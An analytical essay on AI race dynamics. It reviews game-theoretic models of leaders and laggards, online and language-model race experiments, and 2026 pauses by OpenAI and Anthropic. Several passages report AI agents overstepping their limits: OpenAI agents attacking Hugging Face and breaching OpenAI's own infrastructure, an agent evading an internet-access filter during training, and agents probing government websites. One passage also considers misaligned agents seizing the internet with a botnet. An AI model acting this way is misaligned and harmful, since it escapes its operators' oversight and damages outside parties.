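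In the Armstrong model, the laggard never builds anything. It threatens to overtake and the leader adjusts, but only the leader's AI can go wrong. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) drop this assumption in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft from November 2022 that they call preliminary. Researchers writing on the same subject still cited that version in September 2026.

In one model, two states compete to field a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each is at one of three levels of knowledge. In every round, it has some chance of moving up a level and can either wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but it carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. An attempt can also fail without causing a disaster, and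 then the race continues. At the top level of knowledge nothing can go wrong, so both states have a reason to wait.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the leader is at level two and the laggard at level one. If the laggard tries the only version it can build, the chance of disaster is 11 percent. If it first reaches level two, it can build something equally powerful with a 1 percent chance of disaster.

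What the laggard does depends on the level of enmity. If enmity is moderate, the laggard considers an 11 percent risk of disaster too high and waits until it catches up, when both states deploy the safer version. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys immediately despite the risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, because it lowers the laggard's risk from 11 percent to 1 percent. The leader may also rush, since winning quickly could prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

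A laggard whose technology would hardly ever work doesn't gamble, however much it hates its rival. So under high enmity, a laggard is fairly safe when it has little chance of success, dangerous when it is capable but still behind, and less dangerous once it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues prove this only for certain levels of risk and speeds of research, though they find the same pattern in calculations well beyond those ranges. The pattern also holds if a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it.

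The two models reach different conclusions because they differ in one assumption, about who can cause harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's AI matters. In Stafford and colleagues' model, success depends partly on luck, so the state that is behind can deploy first, and its attempt is more dangerous than the leader's because it knows less. The first assumption suits a race to superintelligence, if the first such system would decide the whole contest. The second suits military and cyber uses of AI, where a weaker system can do great damage long before anyone has won. A wide US lead could therefore make American developers more careful and the Chinese military less careful.

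Stafford and colleagues point out that much depends on how a race ends. In their model, it ends when somebody crosses a finish line. If it ended instead when the laggard gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point, when a little more effort could still keep the laggard in the race. That would make the period just before a lead becomes secure the riskiest.

They also find that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it, which matters for a leader that spends its lead on safety research. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state deploys its most powerful version if that version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the total risk of disaster, and only much larger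 improvements would bring it down again. The temptation is weaker where enmity is high, because the states are already using the technology.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

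Each of two states either pauses, which means taking every precaution, or races and accepts a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so *W* plays the part that enmity plays in the Armstrong model.
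- The cost of lost control, *C*, is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, is how far chance rather than capability decides who wins. The authors think of it as doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Take a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *σ* = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 and a cost of lost control twice as large as the value of winning (*C* = 2). If both states behave alike, the leader wins with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)), or 88 percent. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by exp(0.15/*σ*), about 4.5. A sprint therefore raises the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 percent. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

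| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome Subversion when the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. The other three outcomes are Safe Harmony, in which both states pause; Preemption, in which both race; and Trust, in which it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, so each state does what it expects the other to do.

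Repeating the calculation for other gaps and for a higher cost of lost control shows what a lead does:

| Gap | Outcome at *C* = 2 | Chance of lost control | Outcome at *C* = 5 | Chance of lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trust | 0 or 15% | Trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.05 | Preemption | 15% | Trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.2 | Subversion | 6% | Safe Harmony | 0 |
| 0.5 | Subversion | 0.4% | Safe Harmony | 0 |

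A wide lead is the safest position in both cases, unless two tied states manage to trust each other. But at *C* = 2 a slight lead is worse than a tie. The laggard will no longer agree to a mutual pause because it would probably lose, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause alone.

The laggard can also pause without a larger lead. In the case with a gap of 0.2 and *C* = 2, it pauses if *σ* doubles to 0.2, because capability and speed then count for less, or if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.6.

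The paper acknowledges most of the model's weaknesses. The 15 percent figure is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. States choose once and can't react to each other. A state that pauses in the model can still build superintelligence first, and in the case above, the leader pauses and still wins 62 percent of the time. The results therefore describe very careful development better than they describe a moratorium.

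### Slowing to the speed of safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model competitors that can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. The model has two firms, but they think the results might also apply to the US and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* below 1 and sets a threshold for capability. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold.

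A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Let *λ* be the hazard, or how fast the risk of disaster accumulates above the threshold. (If the hazard rises as firms go further above the threshold, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing equally costly.) There are three cases:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two tied firms both earn more by racing, and lasting pacing is impossible.
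- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and universal racing is not.

The middle case exists because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's growth still hurts it. The danger may be large enough for both firms to prefer pacing together but too small for either to slow down against a rival that never will. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

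Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with these values and a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader waits, it slows to the speed of safety while the follower races until it draws level. By the paper's formulas, waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit if the follower then slows down too, but 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so the leader has reason to wait only if it expects the follower to slow down after drawing level.

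The leader in this example has to give up its whole lead for safety, so a wide lead is a reason not to slow down. If the gap is widened beyond about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever than by waiting, even if the follower would slow down once it caught up. A leader at the threshold prefers waiting at every gap only if the danger is above the upper cutoff.

This is nearly the opposite of the Armstrong result. In Armstrong's model, a lead is valuable only because it helps a team win, so a team with a bigger lead than it needs can use the rest to be safer. In this model, a lead earns money every day, so a firm with a bigger lead loses more by waiting. US companies that profit from being ahead look more like the firms in this model, while a government that worries only about being overtaken looks more like the teams in Armstrong's.

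### Hidden capabilities and contested leads

Companies keep their best models in-house for months, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a delay, *L*. Only after this delay does a new model earn money, create risk and become visible to the rival. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unnoticed for a time *L* and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other firm responds.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.38 if the delay is 0.3 and 0.41 if the delay is 1, where 1 is the time a firm needs to add one unit of capability at full speed. Pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 0.6. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing holds whatever the delay, and if it is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with no delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside AI companies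 could in effect shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

Their conclusion seems to contradict the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the models differ in whether competitors can react to each other. In the Armstrong model, teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. In this one, firms keep watching each other, and the prospect of a quick response from rivals deters a firm from speeding up.

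The two economists found a complication in an earlier model, in which firms decide when to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. In a passage that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes, they call transparency "double-edged". Faster news makes it cheaper to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and when both firms wait for proof, neither stops first. News has to travel faster still before stopping first becomes safe. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic, which favours pacing.)

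The delay model also treats hidden systems as harmless until release, which is doubtful. As Clark recounts, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so a company's internal systems can be dangerous before release.

A contested lead differs from a hidden one because the two sides can disagree about the gap even when they see the same evidence. None of these models covers that case directly, but the Armstrong formula can illustrate what could happen. Suppose the true gap is 0.45 and enmity is 0.9. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believes the gap is only 0.1, it chooses 0.11, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 89 percent. The US government would make the same kind of mistake if it planned on the lowest estimate of its lead and the true lead were longer.

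The laggard can misjudge the gap instead. If it believes the gap is 0.1 while the leader chooses 0.5, it will cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and expect to win. It still loses, because it needed to go below 0.05. In the Armstrong model this mistake does no harm, since only the winner's AI affects the outcome. If the laggard can deploy first, as Stafford and colleagues assume, its overconfidence endangers both sides.

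### Is a tie a reason to race less?

People sometimes argue informally that a tie should calm a race. If two countries are level and neither can pull ahead, racing gains them nothing and endangers both, so they should slow down. Arbel and Tokson's point that knowledge leaks to rivals also supports this argument.

The Armstrong model implies the opposite, that a tie is the most dangerous position. When the teams are tied, the slightest cut in safety wins the race, so both keep cutting until they have no safety left to cut. The informal argument holds only if neither side can break the tie.

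Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a tie formally. In his illustrative scenario, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. With a common limit on the computing power each uses for capability research, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, to about 4 percent. Even without a limit, companies would slow to the same pace if they published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger that its own research created.

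Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because companies release work late and keep some of it private. The United States and China are also not in an unbreakable tie. The US has led for years and has far more compute, so each side can reasonably think that extra effort would change its position.

Stafford and colleagues offer another reason why a tie can be calmer. Two evenly matched states can each hope to win with technology that is both powerful and safe, so neither has to gamble. In the moratorium model, tied states can hold back if they trust each other, at least when losing control would be harmful enough. A tie gives both sides a reason to agree to slow down, but it doesn't make either do so alone. Gan finds that if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

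### What the models leave out

In all four main race models, the laggard's capability is either fixed or grows independently of what the leader does. If China's progress depends partly on American AI models, these race models overstate how much the US would give up by being cautious and how easily it could build a wide lead.

The models also treat each side as a single player, which leaves out the rivalry among American companies. Roussel and colleagues mention elections as another complication, since a governing party may care more about the next vote than about the country's long-term interest. Races with more than two competitors raise additional problems.

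The models also assume that the players agree about the danger. In the moratorium model with a gap of 0.2, both states pause if both rate the harm from losing control at 5. If the laggard rates it at 2, it races while the leader pauses. An American lead could therefore lead only the US to hold back if Chinese leaders worried less about losing control, or worried about other things.

In the Armstrong model, no player can steal an AI model, sabotage a data centre or start a war. Those options matter most when one side is about to win, which is also when the Armstrong model makes the leader safest. A safe win counts as a good result whoever wins and whatever the winner does with its power. Countries outside the race are not included.

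Nobody has measured enmity, the winner's advantage or the harm from losing control, and small changes in these values can reverse a model's result. The models also assume that competitors work out their best response to each other and act on it, an assumption that only experiments with real people can check.

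## How people behave when ahead and when behind in experiments

Few experiments have tested how real people behave in an AI race. In the closest test so far, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to race each other online in pairs. Despite its title, the paper provides only weak evidence that falling behind makes people less careful, but stronger evidence that they copy a rival who cuts corners.

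### The race game

Each player ran an imaginary company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

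The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything from the race, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers kept their points from each round whatever they had chosen. Each player could see the other's position, earnings, risk and past choices.

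Under these rules, two players who chose Safe for nine rounds could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 each in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win by half a step, and could expect about 99 points even in the 90 percent version. The same temptation makes ties so dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

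### How people responded to risk

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, all from the second round onward. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing them after seeing the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

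The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. Players chose Unsafe significantly more often in that version than in either of the others, so they did not ignore risk altogether. But they responded to it far less than theory predicts. The paper includes an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed that model and report its predictions at the main setting:

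| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human data by making behaviour in the model more random and less sensitive to earnings.

### Copying and position

The data supported neither hypothesis, so the researchers looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings are less reliable because an analyst who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

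The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. Players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe themselves. But in the regression that the researchers registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057, when the usual threshold is 0.05).

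The paper also reports that players chose Unsafe less often when ahead and more often when behind. This effect is much more fragile. It is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis takes account of each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. Both figures also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the first analysis gives the effect in the other cases:

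| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

The last three figures may not differ reliably from zero, but the effect of position depends significantly on the player's own last move (p = 0.011). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time, so decisions that followed an Unsafe move probably make up more than half of the total. In a simpler analysis that ignores the player's last move, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly so.

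Pham and colleagues found that race winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. This is to be expected, because both players started level and Unsafe was the faster choice, so a player could get ahead only by choosing it more often than the opponent. Comparing leaders with laggards therefore partly means comparing bold players with cautious ones. Giving some players a head start at random would separate the effect of being ahead from the traits of players who tend to get ahead.

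The rules also gave laggards a good reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the higher pay at no risk. But in a real AI race, an accident in the laggard's laboratory could harm the laggard and everyone else.

Older research gives some support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han cite contest experiments, unrelated to AI, in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

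The two researchers recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. They acknowledge that their experiment can't show that such policies would work, because every player faced the same competition and only the maximum risk varied. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the subject.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

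The models' behaviour varied much less than people's. The researchers sorted 760 records of play into 11 common patterns, and people's play appeared in all 11. Claude Opus 5's play appeared in only two, each of which began with both players choosing Safe. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did.

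GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons, judging by which facts best predicted each choice. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For people, the gap in the race accounted for only 14 percent, which suggests that copying the opponent mattered more to them than their position.

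The study also included races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In line with the falling-behind idea, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent when last. But when its instructions described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 percent of the time and those in last place 50 percent. The researchers suspect this happened because the boldest players had moved into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on either model, but it also changed the payments, so the study can't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

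Describing the executive as a risk-taker had a much larger effect than the executive's position in the race. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also may not have understood the race very well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Researchers who use language models in place of people in simulated AI races could therefore get results that depend mostly on the model and wording they choose.

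### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a board game in which typically four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). A game takes four to five hours. The creators also made an online version but find the board game more instructive.

Players have many more options than Safe and Unsafe, including negotiation and war. This makes the game more realistic but the evidence from it weaker. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws its lessons from the experiences of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Nobody varied the size of a lead while keeping everything else the same. Ross Gruetzemacher also helped create the game, which may have made him more likely to notice the lessons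 it was designed to teach.

The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, cites a war game in which runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict when one side is about to win. A state that is behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks", according to the passage it quotes, because no treaty guarantees its autonomy after the winner deploys its AI. The threat would apply to any state not allied with the winner.

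By this reasoning, a win by either side would be dangerous partly because of how the other might react, whether that is China or the United States and its allies. A clear lead doesn't remove this danger, because the side that is behind has the most reason to attack when it is sure to lose. Aschenbrenner would offer China guarantees only once the United States was clearly winning, but the pattern in the game suggests that the guarantees may need to come earlier.

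The attacks in the game are weak evidence that real states might strike first, although *The Manhattan Trap* treats them as evidence of this. Starting a war in a game harms no one. Players' choices also depend heavily on how much power the rules give the winner. If winning means complete control over everyone else, attacking is a sensible move in the game. The attacks do show that people playing a losing government can find war a reasonable choice, a possibility that the main race models leave out.

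### From small stakes to states

In the online experiment, players competed for £2 and had two minutes for each decision. Governments have far more at stake, and they have intelligence agencies and months to deliberate, so they may calculate better than the players. They may also do worse, because elections and rivalries between departments can distort their decisions.

Even so, the experiment is a fair test of the race models' assumption that competitors play their best response. Players often failed to do so, even with simple rules, full information and their own money at stake. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, they did much better if both stayed safe than if both cut corners, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. The exact thresholds in race models, such as the gap at which a leader starts to hold back, therefore deserve little trust as predictions of how people will behave.

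The experiment is less useful for judging the models' claims about leads. Leaders in Armstrong and colleagues' model become safer as their lead grows, but players in the experiment did so only when both had just chosen Safe, and the evidence for that is borderline. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable laggard gambles when enmity is high. This resembles the reported effect of falling behind in the experiment, but there a player's setback could not harm the opponent. Nobody began with a wide lead, and both players knew the exact gap, so the experiment provides no evidence about a contested lead like the one between the United States and China.

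Copying best fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms watch and respond to each other. It can spread danger when the other player chooses Unsafe, or reward restraint when they choose Safe. If governments behaved the same way, visible American restraint might do more to make China careful than a few extra months of lead would. But each side would have to see what the other was doing. Players in the experiment saw every choice as soon as the round ended, whereas a rival cannot easily see models that companies keep in-house.

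## What US companies and the US government have done with the lead

The case for a lead assumes that whoever is ahead will use the extra time to be careful. US developers were ahead of China throughout 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or paused frontier work that year. OpenAI did so after incidents or bad test results. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run is the clearest case of a developer slowing down when nothing had gone wrong. The US government has mostly treated the lead as a reason not to slow down.

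### A national lead and a domestic race

A country's lead is its best company's lead, and American companies follow one another closely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Suppose one US company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer and six weeks ahead of its closest American rival. If it stops for three months while everyone else carries on, it ends up six weeks behind that rival. The US lead over China shrinks only to six and a half months, because the rival is now in front. But the pause achieves little, because the rival reaches the next level of capability only six weeks later than the company would have.

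Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), which quotes the company's statement second-hand.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the same reasoning as the argument for a US lead, except that the competitor need not be Chinese. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind, Anthropic can decline to pause however far behind China is.

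Anthropic has given up some of its lead over domestic rivals. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company. This supports the idea that a leader who is months ahead will give up some of that time. But Anthropic delayed only the release, and selected partners were using a preview in the meantime.

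### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused some of its training after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August the company said it had put a two-week pause on some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

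The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, so in both accounts the pause followed an incident.

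OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

None of these reasons involves China. A lead may have made the decisions easier, but a company whose agents attack outsiders has good reason to stop even if it is behind, because it faces lawsuits, angry customers and regulators. OpenAI also stopped while Anthropic was close enough to overtake it. Its pauses are therefore better evidence that a frightening incident can outweigh competition than that a comfortable lead makes companies cautious.

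### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments changed his mind about speed. First, AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

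Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not propose to halt training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

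His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

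Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others see what the company does but does not slow it down. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree on a speed limit could break antitrust law. Amodei would prefer regulation that covers every US frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate.

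Amodei's essay treats the US lead mainly as a limit on how much time developers can gain by slowing down. He says coordinated pacing could give them the time they need without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". But he hopes for an extra year or two, and he says US models lead by 6 to 12 months, so the United States could fall behind before then unless Chinese progress also slows. He therefore supports the export controls and action against distillation that Anthropic had already recommended, along with better protection against theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

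*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, says there is a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It compares Amodei's plan to the Subversion outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to the column, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and taking away its chips does not make it more afraid. This criticism is only partly fair to Amodei. In that model, a wider gap can make disaster much less likely even if the laggard keeps racing, because the laggard rarely wins.

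The column's objection about verification is harder to answer. Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

Critics also question Anthropic's motive for calling for pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when it made the call. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. It adds that METR, the nonprofit Amodei suggests as an evaluator, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and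 is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

Limiting the pace of AI development for everyone would suit whoever is ahead when the limit begins. That is a reason to examine the details of Anthropic's proposals. It also suggests that a lead could make a company more cautious out of self-interest, because the company may support a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind it.

### The six-week delay

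Amodei reported in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic alone had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

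La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from improving capability to alignment and safety, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

This delay comes closest to what would be expected if the argument for a lead is right. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is between an eighth and a quarter of his estimate of the lead over China, and perhaps half of a lead over an American rival. According to the newsletter thezvi, he also argues in the essay that the US advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. So the lead was part of his public case for caution, although he gave higher safety standards as the reason for the delay.

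Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it would delay pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

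WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the six-week delay loses as much progress as about 12 weeks would have at the old pace. But a company that resumes at double speed in January will still be moving much faster than it did in 2025.

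### The proposed waiting period

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on the essay. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, and give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

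If a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, Anthropic's present rule would let each model help build its successor for 106 of those days. A 90-day wait would reduce that to 30 days, and the company would have to rely on an older model during the wait. The rule's weak point is its exemption for safety research, because companies would have to separate that work from capability research, and Anthropic currently makes that distinction itself.

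The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. The others are mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and a power to block models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the tests and audits will have any force, and says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

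The AI Futures Project thinks the approach is too modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. A lead of a few months is useful in this plan because it leaves time to negotiate, even if it is too short to solve alignment.

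Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi notes that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from concern about China.

### What rivals did

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the first essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that case, the race would continue inside the companies.

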